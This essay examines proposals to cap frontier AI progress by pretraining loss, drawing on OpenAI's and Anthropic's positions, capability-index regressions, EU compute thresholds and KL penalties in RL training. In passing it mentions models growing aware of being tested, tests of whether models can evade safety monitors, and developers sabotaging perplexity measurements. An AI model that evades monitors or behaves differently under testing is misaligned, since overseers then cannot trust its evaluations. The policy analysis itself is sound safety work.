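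Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. The proposed response is a series of common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

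Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader case in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each step up. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grow. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, says this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh if the milestones for raising the limits are demanding and someone outside the company checks them, but the proposal's effectiveness depends almost entirely on those details.

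There may be little time to settle these questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one.

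The steep part of the fit covers less than a year, and OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on RL, which Kaplan considers a drawback when using it to set a limit.

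Kaplan compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
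| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's abilities, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to provide only a lower bound.

Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's curve, which shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Pachocki's claim that surprising abilities mainly come from better prediction therefore fits 2026 much better than the previous two years, though RL may have contributed a good deal even in 2026.

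Kaplan worries that a cap would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, RL. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods. Capabilities might then jump once the limit rose.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, so the two sides are closer than they appear in the argument over a "speed limit". They disagree mainly about how much weight to give the base model.

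### Whether later training adds a predictable amount

The figures for o1 and o3 don't by themselves rule out a limit on loss. If RL always added about 20 points to the capability score, a regulator could set the limit 20 points lower. The proposal works best if the gain is predictable, and fails if a new training method can add more than anyone allowed for.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Together, these explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models whose base models had equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, a ratio of 52% (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%).

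If the same held under a cap, progress would continue at about half speed. A two-year cap would allow a gain of nearly 14 points, slightly more than the best open models gained in one year without a cap. Ivanov thinks such a cap might still be worth having, but is unsure the result would hold for the leading closed models, especially if later training became the only way to improve.

The good fit supports Pachocki more than the half-speed result does, because it suggests that later training added a fairly regular amount. But Ivanov included only reasoning models, so the sample leaves out the jump from ordinary chat models to reasoning models, where Kaplan found the largest change at equal loss. Release date also stands in for everything that improved over time, including the amount of computation a model uses to answer. The regression can describe steady progress with known methods, but it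 is little help in anticipating new ones.

An analysis by the research group Epoch AI shows how hard it is to isolate RL's contribution. Capabilities began to improve faster at around the time that developers started using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and giving them more computation for answering. One index, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no speed-up. In that test, models have no external tools and get only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions. RL's contribution to a base model may therefore depend on what people later allow the model to do.

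The timing can vary between companies too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. It suggests that both changes could come from large-scale RL on reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. This is a guess from sparse data, but if it is right, a limit on loss would have treated the two companies alike during a year when OpenAI was getting far more out of its base models.

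Tools and search widen the gap further, since a system such as AlphaEvolve can make discoveries while its model's pretraining loss stays the same.

### Comparing and manipulating the score

Even as a measure of pretraining, perplexity is hard to compare across companies. If two models give the same sentence a total probability of e^(−12), but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit per token would make its models look closer to the threshold than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and several people responded that such an adjustment was not hard. Each company also currently measures loss on its own test data, which makes comparison harder.

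A cap also gives developers a reason to make the score worse. Ivanov notes that a model giving the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except when a developer deliberately sabotages it on a known dataset. An auditor could make sabotage harder by choosing the test text in secret and checking for tokens with implausibly low probabilities.

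### Rules that count later training

Some rules depend on how much training came after the original model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider with its own legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out how much computation the original used, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The guidelines set that threshold at 10²³ operations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one that may pose systemic risk.

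The Commission reasoned that a modification of this size probably changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks significantly. At the time, it expected few modifications to qualify. The rule does not cover the original developer's RL, which the guidelines treat as part of the same model's life cycle.

Computation is easier to document than a change in behaviour, and a fixed threshold spares small companies from taking on heavy duties every time they adapt a model. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Neither TTT-Discover's $500 training runs nor the narrow fine-tuning that causes wider misbehaviour would use close to a third of the computation that trained a large model.

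Developers' early safety frameworks used similar triggers to decide when to repeat dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new tests when *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The companies have since revised these frameworks, and OpenAI's April 2025 version put more emphasis on testing each new frontier model and any update with an unexpectedly large gain.

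Anthropic said it counted months because it had no more precise way to estimate how much the later improvements added. That was a reasonable stopgap, but progress is uneven. At Ivanov's average rate, six months of improvement at a fixed perplexity adds about 3.5 points. OpenAI gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index in the roughly seven months between GPT-4o and o1. Counting months would have prompted a new test at about the right time, but it could not have predicted so large a gain.

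### How much closeness training still enforces

Unlike a limit on perplexity or a count of computation, a KL penalty directly penalizes a model's distance from a reference model. Yet recent open training recipes have mostly weakened the penalty, changed the reference model, or removed the penalty.

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model that began RL from a purely pretrained model, it kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model. However, it set the coefficient at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. In Mroueh's idealised version of GRPO, a coefficient of 0.001 allows a single update to multiply the odds of success by at least e²⁰⁰⁰. A penalty this weak cannot keep any behaviour that matters in practice rare if training rewards it. The penalty may still steady individual training steps, but that is a different purpose from keeping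 the model close to its base model.

DAPO's developers dropped the penalty in 2025 because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from its starting point, and they saw no need to prevent this. Mistral gave a similar reason for dropping it from Magistral. Its researchers found that the model moved far under GRPO even with a penalty, so running a second copy of the model as the reference wasn't worth the computation.

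DeepSeek adjusted the penalty by subject for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025, and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. This makes sense when a program can check the answer, but there is still a case for a stronger penalty when the grader is a learned reward model.

Practice in 2026 is still mixed. Databricks kept a penalty with a moving reference, as ProRL had, while Xiaomi's stated objective for MiMo-V2.6 has no such penalty. Many of these recipes still use clipping, which doesn't limit how far the model moves over thousands of updates.

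These choices make sense for developers who want capable models and trust their graders. They also mean that any remaining closeness to the pretrained model is largely a by-product of learning from the model's own answers.
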